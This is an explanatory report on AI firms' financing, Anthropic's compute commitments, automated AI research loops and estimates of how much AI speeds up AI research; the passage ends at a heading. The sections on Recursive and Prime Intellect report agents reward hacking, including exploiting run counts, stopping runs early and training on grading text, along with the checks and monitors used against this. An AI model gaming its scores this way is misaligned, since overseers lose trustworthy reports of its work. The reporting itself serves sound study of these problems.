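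Financing is circular when a supplier gives money to a customer, who uses it to buy from the supplier. Suppose a chip maker invests $100 million in a start-up. The start-up spends $60 million of it on cloud computing, and the cloud provider spends $30 million of that on more of the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's own money has paid for $30 million of its sales. Under normal accounting, the chip maker records its shares in the start-up as an asset and the $30 million as revenue. Its sales rise immediately, while any loss on the shares appears only later.

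None of this is improper in itself. Car makers have lent money to car buyers for a century, and those loans pay for real cars. The arrangement becomes a problem if investors take the $30 million as a sign of independent demand and so pay more for the chip maker's shares.

Recursive's funding is only loosely circular. Neither Amazon nor AWS appears among the investors in the May round, and Nvidia and AMD do not rent computers to Recursive under the AWS contract. If the two chip makers supplied a fifth of the round, or $130 million, most of the money for AWS would still come from investors that don't sell chips to Amazon. Some of the rent may also pay for Amazon's own chips.

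Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had recently invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and had committed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic, in turn, has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon also sells access to Claude to its own business customers. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake. These were paper gains rather than revenue from customers, and $12.3 billion of them came from marking up the stake's value after other investors paid a higher price.

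Amazon's $25 billion in new investment would cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's $100 billion spending commitment. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

Suppliers can also lend instead of buying shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an arrangement in which the chip company Broadcom lends Anthropic $42 billion, through notes, to cover its chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt, which leaves Anthropic more cash now but a larger debt to repay from future revenue. At that rate, each $1 billion borrowed grows to about $1.54 billion after five years.

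To show that suppliers inflate demand by investing in their customers, critics would need evidence that those customers buy chips or computing they wouldn't otherwise want. Signs would include idle machines and contracts that make the investment depend on a purchase or set prices well above the market. It would also help to know what share of a supplier's sales goes to companies it has funded, and whether those companies cancel their orders when the funding stops, which would show that their demand depended on it.

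Anthropic's accounts suggest the opposite, at least for 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing that quarter, and its operating result went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A company with idle machines would have had little reason to spend that much. The start-ups, by contrast, have almost no customers, so investors' money pays for nearly all their compute. Some of that money will also become revenue for the frontier labs, since Discovery Loop plans to use their models.

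### Alphabet's stakes in its own competitors

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and has also invested in at least three companies that compete with it on self-improving AI. It backed Recursive through GV and invested directly in Discovery Loop, whose founders came from Google. It is also a major funder of Anthropic, although Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of this funding conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets.

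These investments make sense as insurance. Alphabet can easily afford to lose the money if Google DeepMind builds self-improving AI first, and if one of the other companies does, Alphabet owns part of it. Google also rents out computing power, so a successful competitor may still be a good customer. Senior researchers who want to leave will leave anyway, and buying shares in their new company gives Alphabet a stake in their later work.

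The revenue condition on the $30 billion protects Google but makes Anthropic's position riskier. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic could lose sales and funding at the same time, while still owing money for the computing capacity it had reserved.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic had to disclose those obligations when it applied to sell shares to the public. In a filing on 2 November 2026, it reported $895.4 billion in future purchase and lease commitments. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing and the infrastructure behind it.

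The three start-up rounds together come to less than a quarter of one percent of that total. But the start-ups have already raised their money, while Anthropic's bills run until 2045, and much of its computing will serve customers instead of research. The next year's bill is a fairer measure. Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, or about $194 million a day. Mirendil's entire round would cover roughly one day of that, and all three rounds together about eleven.

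At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year in revenue, slightly less than the commitments due over the next year. It also has other costs, so it needs to keep growing or keep raising money. Its first public share sale, in November, raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls this the largest such sale ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. The proceeds would cover about 14 months of commitments at the coming year's rate.

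The headline total is not entirely firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier figure, nearly a quarter, comes with conditions or rights to terminate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. About half of the $900.9 billion falls before the end of 2030. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

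Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at a conference in December 2025 that the company must reserve computing years before it knows how much revenue that computing will bring in. If it reserves too little, customers go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said Anthropic therefore plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That is cautious for a fast-growing company, but taken literally, it leaves roughly a one in ten chance that growth falls below the forecast. The payments are large enough that such a shortfall would matter to many other businesses.

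### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, examines what such a shortfall could do to the wider financial system. The Bank acknowledges that AI investment has supported global economic growth, but it describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread to others.

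The Bank of England's main concern is borrowing by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest networks of data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that they will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If chip makers and data-centre operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

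Some of the debt is hard for outsiders to see. A cloud company may have a separate legal entity borrow to build a data centre, which the cloud company then leases. The loan appears in the entity's accounts, even though the cloud company has promised years of rent and may have guaranteed part of the debt. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total at more than $4 trillion, including obligations of this kind.

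If investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue, AI companies would find it harder to raise money and would try to cut or renegotiate their computing contracts. Cloud providers would then have less rental income to cover their leases and bonds, and would order fewer chips. Falling share prices could also force investors who had borrowed money to sell other assets, including government bonds, so losses in technology could reach people who had never invested in it.

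In the week before the report was published, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value, a partial test of how a fall in share prices would affect other markets. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank found that the effects on other markets had been limited. It cautioned that a more severe shock might spread further.

The self-improvement start-ups are too small to cause a crisis of this kind. They raised their announced rounds by selling shares, so if one of them failed, most of the loss would fall on investors who had knowingly taken the risk. But the start-ups would be among the first to suffer in a crisis, because they have little or no revenue and depend on investors funding another round. The cash that Recursive has not promised to AWS could employ a small team for years but would buy very little more compute.

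## How an automated research loop works

An automated research loop starts with a program that already works, such as a script that trains a small language model, and a way to score it. An AI agent suggests a change, edits the script, runs it and reads the new score. If the score is better, the edited script becomes the starting point for the next attempt. The agent may repeat this hundreds of times while nobody watches. In outline:

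```
best  = starting script                  # people supply this
score = test(best)
log   = empty

repeat until time runs out:
    idea      = propose(goal, best, log)
    candidate = edit(best, idea)
    result    = test(candidate)          # same time limit and measure every time
    if result beats score and confirm(candidate):
        best  = candidate
        score = result
    add idea, result and decision to log
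```

A language model carries out `propose` and `edit`, and ordinary software carries out `test`. The goal is usually a page of written instructions. The `confirm` step repeats a promising experiment and checks for signs of cheating, though the simplest loops leave it out. The model's weights don't change during the search, so without the log as its memory, the agent would keep suggesting ideas that had already failed. The agent also uses the log to see which kinds of change have helped so far and choose the next experiment accordingly.

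Until recently it was unclear whether an AI could turn most of its own ideas into working experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes software that turned a large share of frontier models' ideas into working experiments and ran many of them in parallel. When each round's experiment scores guided the next round of ideas, the system found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard reinforcement learning method.

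### Autoresearch, the smallest example

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was then working independently, published Autoresearch, a version of this loop that runs on a single AI chip. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, about 630 lines of code, and the agent may change any of it. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes and revises.

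Karpathy left an agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). Together, the changes made a larger, though still small, model train 11% faster. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried autoresearch overnight on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

Most of the changes were modest. Garry's List reproduces a chart of 83 experiments, of which the loop kept 15. The agent halved the amount of text the model processed before each update, doubled one of the learning rates (which control how far each update moves the weights), and shortened the span of earlier text available to some layers. Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to tune models automatically. Kahn notes that AutoML tends to rely on random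 variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose what to try, while an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that earlier automated searches for better model designs were "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that can write any code, learn from previous experiments and use the internet.

Karpathy acknowledged on Hacker News that without more specific instructions the agent falls back on "something resembling hyperparameter tuning", meaning the adjustment of numerical settings. For the next round, he told it to look for ideas in a related project. The agent then wrote new components for the model, some of which helped, and the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. So the agent could do more than tuning, but a person had told it where to look.

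The agent was tuning a different and much weaker model, which never took over proposing changes, so the agent itself didn't improve either. Autoresearch automates AI research, but it isn't recursive by the definition used earlier.

### Why the time limit and the score are fixed

Every autoresearch experiment trains a model for five minutes, not counting start-up. The fixed time matters because the agent can change the model's size. A bigger model usually learns more from each training step, but each step takes longer. If every version got the same number of steps, the agent could improve the score just by making the model bigger and using more computing time. With a fixed time limit, a bigger model gets fewer steps, so it scores better only if the extra learning per step outweighs the lost steps. The limit also allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

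The score is bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability to the piece that actually comes next. The scoring code computes:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of those probabilities) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

A perfect predictor would score zero. A model that reads text in longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average error per piece can't be compared with that of a model using shorter ones. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes keeps the comparison fair if the vocabulary changes, because the text has the same number of bytes either way.

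An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *autoresearch* (2026) argues that these two fixed points make the keep-or-reject step trustworthy, because each decision compares like with like. The comparison is fair, but it can still be imprecise. Training begins from random numbers, so the same script gives slightly different scores on different runs, and a loop that tests each idea once will sometimes keep a change that was just lucky. Later ideas then have to beat that lucky score. The comparison also holds only for one chip and one time limit, since a faster chip fits more training into five minutes and may favour a different model.

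### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Autoresearch builds only on its best version, so it can get stuck in the dead ends that open-ended search is meant to escape. Two systems from 2025 had already addressed this by keeping many versions at once.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve stores programs and their scores in a database. For each attempt, it picks a promising program to improve and shows it to a group of language models, along with earlier programs, their scores and a description of the task. A model replies with specific replacements for parts of the code. Software applies these, tests the resulting program and adds it to the database. The database ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity, and drops some when full.

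The models can write programs that search for solutions instead of solving the problem directly, as they did in the mathematical work reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). This makes good use of a model that takes a lot of compute to run, since one reply can produce a program that checks a vast number of possibilities with little compute.

Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve its own systems. Google Cloud reports that a better job-scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The code must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time before the change. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so a model helped speed up the training of its own family, although only very slightly.

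The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the same idea to the agents themselves. It began with one simple coding agent and built up an archive of altered copies. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own failed tests, proposed a new feature for itself and wrote the code. The software first tested each new agent on ten tasks to save money, and added more only if it did well, up to 200 for the strongest. Any agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even with a poor score.

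The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark with problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes would look familiar to a software engineer, such as viewing selected lines instead of whole files, replacing exact pieces of text, and having a model pick the best of several attempts at a problem.

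Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered. When the original agent, and none of its improved successors, made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. When each agent built only on the latest version, one bad change held back everything after it. The archive avoided that problem, and the final agent's lineage included two steps where the score fell.

The improvements also carried over to a different model. The search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. An agent evolved only on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. This is good evidence that the gains weren't specific to one test. However, a single run of the search took about two weeks.

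### Recursive's three records

Recursive builds on this work. Its system runs many lines of research at once, keeps useful findings from earlier experiments and combines the promising branches. The table shows the results Recursive published in June 2026.

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
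| NanoGPT Speedrun | Seconds to train a small model to a set standard | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% less time |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 programs for AI chips (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap closed |

The first benchmark is Karpathy's task. The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the task together. The improvement of 0.0263 bits per byte raised the average probability the model gave each correct byte (a geometric mean) from 52.2% to about 53.2%. Training time gives a better sense of the improvement's value. Recursive's version reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times faster than the community's best version.

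Recursive also started its system from a much cruder script, which scored 1.059. The system brought this down to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best but well short of the 0.9109 it reached from Karpathy's script. That suggests the human choices in Karpathy's script still helped. Recursive cautions that the result from the cruder script doesn't prove the system discovered its improvements independently, because the underlying models may already have known many of the public techniques.

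In the NanoGPT Speedrun, competitors race to train a small language model until its error on unseen text falls to 3.28. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 27 equally likely pieces of text. By May 2025, competitors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to about three. Saving another 2.2 seconds is a small gain on a task that skilled people had already optimized thoroughly.

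SOL-ExecBench scores kernels, the short programs that carry out the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. A score of 1.0 means reaching the estimated best the hardware can do. Recursive cut the gap between the best score and 1.0 from 0.301 to 0.246, a reduction of 18%. The score itself rose by about 8%, and the 18% figure doesn't mean that the kernels run 18% faster.

Recursive's system checks a better score for luck and reward hacking before counting it as progress. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. For example, an agent could train the model on the text used to grade it. For the NanoChat comparison, Recursive first removed some minor reward hacks from the community's best script. To account for luck, it then ran the script with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and averaged the scores to get 0.9372. Recursive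 also published the results of its runs so that others could inspect them.

Recursive chose these benchmarks partly because they have clear measures, little randomness and scoring that it could protect against cheating. Much of AI research has none of these advantages. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, distinguished genuinely self-improving systems from short autoresearch runs when he spoke about the results.

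### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Recursive's results don't show how much depends on the language model inside the loop. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect gave 18 models the same research task and ran the experiment 153 times. Each agent had eight high-end AI chips and no internet access, and some worked for more than a week.

The task was another version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, scored by the number of training steps needed to reach an error of 3.28. The agents began with a script that took 3,290 steps. The best human entry took 2,600, or 690 fewer. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was.

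To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times, with seeds it could not change, and get an average error below 3.27859. This was slightly stricter than the target of 3.28, so that a version with a true average of 3.28 would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. Those figures imply that a single run typically varies by about 0.0013. With one run instead of eight, that version would pass by luck about one time in seven, and an agent that tried 100 useless changes would wrongly count about 14 of them as improvements.

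In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, models had exploited the choice of how many runs to count and had stopped runs too early, so the company was stricter this time. A separate AI monitor checked the agents every hour. It found no cheating in hundreds of reports, and Prime Intellect eventually switched it off and did its own checks.

These are the best results for some of the models:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the 690 steps saved |
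|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, which is more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 then. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so the best results also reflect some luck and differences in running time. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for luck and running time to explain, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared models after the same amount of time, number of experiments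 or amount of generated text.

Nearly all the models proposed similar ideas, and the difference in results came from how they tested them. Weaker models rejected an approach after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the rest of the script had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had abandoned. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

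The stronger agents also tended to check what they were told. Prime Intellect's instructions gave a figure for the random variation that was slightly too high. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best. In 42, it went on to find that even the same script with the same seed gives slightly different results, because the chips' calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. That variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller improvements, without using more compute, by testing two versions with the same seed.

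### How much of the progress is new

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published techniques, such as limiting how large the weights can grow or averaging them near the end of training. This is still useful work, and much human research also combines known ideas. The lack of novelty surprised Prime Intellect, which could not tell whether the models or the task was responsible. A speedrun rewards reliable small gains, so an agent has little reason to spend days on a strange idea that will probably fail. When Prime Intellect let a few agents search for papers, they became slightly less creative.

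*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) looks more closely at individual edits, using 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve. The tasks were mathematics and programming contests, not AI training. A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types, and in a blind check, people mostly agreed with its labels.

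Tuning numbers was the most common type of edit, but edits that changed the structure of a program had about 1.5 times the odds of improving the score. The systems also wasted a lot of effort, as about 30% of the lines of code they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. This share grew over time in nearly every run.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned the numbers in them with Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method that uses past results to choose which values to try next. After 24 tests, it matched or beat the final result of the whole run for 13 of 15 programs. The language models had found a good structure early on, but a much cheaper method could have made most of the later improvements, so a sensible loop would use both.

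### What people still decide

In all these systems, software can propose a change, write the code, run the experiment, score it, record the result and choose what to try next. People chose the problem, the starting script, the measure of success, the time limit, the files the agent could not change and what would count as proof.

Within those limits, agents need little help. Prime Intellect used an automated message to tell stuck agents to carry on. But Turing Post observes that agents can complete the cycle of experiments but tend to stay within the original approach until a person suggests another, as happened in Karpathy's second round.

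The choice of problem may matter most, because the loop needs a result it can grade. In the weak-to-strong study described earlier, two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the performance gap they were studying. Anthropic's agents closed 97% in five days for about $18,000, although people had specified the problem and the measure.

### Why a record on a small benchmark may not carry over

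Five-minute experiments favor the changes that help a model learn fastest in those five minutes. One commenter on Hacker News cited storing numbers less precisely, which speeds up early training but may stop the model from improving later. A change like that would pass every test in the loop and then spoil a run lasting weeks. Another commenter suggested projecting each version's learning curve forward and giving rejected versions that look promising a longer run. This would help, but each longer run uses time that could have gone to dozens of short ones.

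Model size causes a similar problem, because the best settings for a small model may be wrong for a large one. The leaderboard for nanochat, the project that autoresearch simplifies, therefore accepts an improvement only if it works at several model sizes. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over to a larger model, but that model was tiny compared with those at frontier labs, where the training code is also much longer than 630 lines.

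Even a stand-in much closer to the real task can mislead. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, Kimi K3 used a quick simulation to improve a formula in the training procedure. The target value was 1. The standard formula gave values between 0.68 and 1.13, while the new one stayed within 0.001 of the target. But when Kimi K3 tried the new formula in actual training, the error rose slightly.

Testing ideas at full size costs too much to do often. At an illustrative $3 an hour per chip, a five-minute experiment on one chip costs 25 cents, and 700 of them cost $175. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for a month costs about $21.6 million. No company can run hundreds of those and keep the best. Karpathy expects labs to have agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at "increasingly larger scales". Each step up costs more and allows fewer attempts, so choosing which ideas to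 promote becomes one of the most valuable decisions in the process.

Some improvements avoid most of this difficulty. A kernel that produces the same numbers in less time can't harm what the model learns, and engineers can time it on the real hardware before using it. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving for Gemini came from a kernel like this. Recursive's SOL-ExecBench result is therefore more likely to be useful at scale than its NanoChat record, if the large model's calculations have the same shape as those in the benchmark.

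## How much AI speeds up AI research, and whether the gains compound

Research acceleration is how many times faster a lab's AI improves than it did in a stated earlier period. It is a more direct measure of how much sooner a frontier lab will have its next model than the result of a small experiment. If an agent makes a small model train 11% faster after two days of experiments, for example, we can infer little about when the lab's next model will arrive. The best public estimate of research acceleration, for Anthropic in 2026, is about two. People at Anthropic report speedups of four or even twelve, but these can be compatible with an overall speedup of two because they describe people's own work, not the lab's overall progress.

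### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, staffing, AI use, and benchmark scores for released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

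According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

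METR's estimate depends more on the choice of method than that interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, according to METR. The newest models are also more difficult to measure because the benchmarks are running out of hard questions.

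The evidence for a sustained acceleration depends heavily on a few unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Mythos arrived, and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. But the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well, which would mean a smaller acceleration.

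METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It bases this judgment on interviews and internal data, most of which Anthropic did not allow it to publish. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure in its forecasts. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

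METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". So Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace with AI that still mostly assists people. Many forecasters had expected progress to speed up this much only when full automation was much closer. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

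### Other explanations for the faster progress

Anthropic's models may have started improving faster because the company got the same benefit from reasoning models that OpenAI had a year earlier, which would have little to do with AI assistance. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no comparable speedup until late 2025, so each lab has sped up once, by a factor of about two.

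Future scores should help settle this. If the cause was a one-time benefit from a new training method, Anthropic's models would improve at a faster but steady rate. If the main cause is AI assistance and the assistants keep getting better, the rate should keep rising. A year of data from a handful of models is too little to distinguish a steady rate from a rising one.

A different objection concerns the compute that labs use for experiments, as opposed to the final training of a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Counting those chips as a separate cause reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

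software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If research labour, including work done by AI, and compute both double, progress becomes twice as fast, but doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast.

Whether this applies to Anthropic depends on how its use of chips has changed. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that growth in labour has accelerated while growth in compute has not. Tadepalli's argument is strongest if Anthropic moved chips from other uses to experiments, since its experiment compute could then have grown faster even while its total compute grew at the old rate.

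### What the labs report

Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. According to Anthropic, it began rising in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

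Tom's Hardware reports two more results from the essay. Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. This is a large improvement in one skill, but its value to the lab depends on how much time such code takes up. For example, AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of one piece of code cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

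Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, but this figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that share without using any human time and staff did the rest at their old pace, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual gain could be smaller, because people supervise the tasks Claude leads, or larger, because Claude helps with many of the others.

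OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a task without help. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company looked separately at agent use, research activity and results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
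| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to give agents, so some of the improvement since March may come from staff picking more suitable tasks.

To see how such success rates affect a researcher's time, suppose a task takes three hours by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends 20 minutes explaining the task and checking the result, then does the task by hand if the agent has failed. At a 46% success rate, the task takes just under two hours on average, a speedup of about 1.5. The speedup is 3.1 at a 79% success rate and 1.2 at 25%. This example ignores partly finished work that the researcher can still use and errors that the researcher misses.

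### Why self-reported speedups are unreliable

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that its results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who refused probably benefit more from AI than those who took part, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit.

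People also report larger gains when asked about speed than when asked about value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median speedup of 3 times, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when the result is worth little.

Surveys inside the labs have the same problem, and respondents may also know what their employer hopes to hear. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. In a March survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output.

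In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposed a stricter definition: AI speeds up labour fourfold if the company would be just as happy without AI but with staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had sped up labour that much.

### How a twelvefold speedup becomes a twofold one

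Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. A job that used to take ten hours now takes five hours for the unchanged half and 25 minutes for the rest:

speedup = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

A researcher who uses AI for half of their work may feel 12 times faster during that half, but they finish less than twice as many jobs overall. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the overall speedup would be only twofold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

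*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar overall figure by different reasoning. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. Cotra argues that AI must speed up research labour roughly tenfold to double a lab's overall pace, for three reasons.

A model's abilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, about elevenfold a year in total with threefold from algorithms, give a similar figure of about 3.2 times.

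Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, four times as much labour only doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, and tripling the speed takes nine times as much.

Finally, a lab that works faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Anthropic has already had months of faster progress, so it now needs more labour to keep the same pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 from internal models, which roughly agrees with the estimate but is weak support for it. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold that its own safety policy sets for AI-driven acceleration.

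In the Amdahl example, faster agents bring almost no further benefit until AI can do the other half of the job. In Cotra's account, AI instead already speeds up nearly everything a researcher does, and more labour still helps, but less and less, because experiments and good ideas are limited.

### What eight times as much code implies

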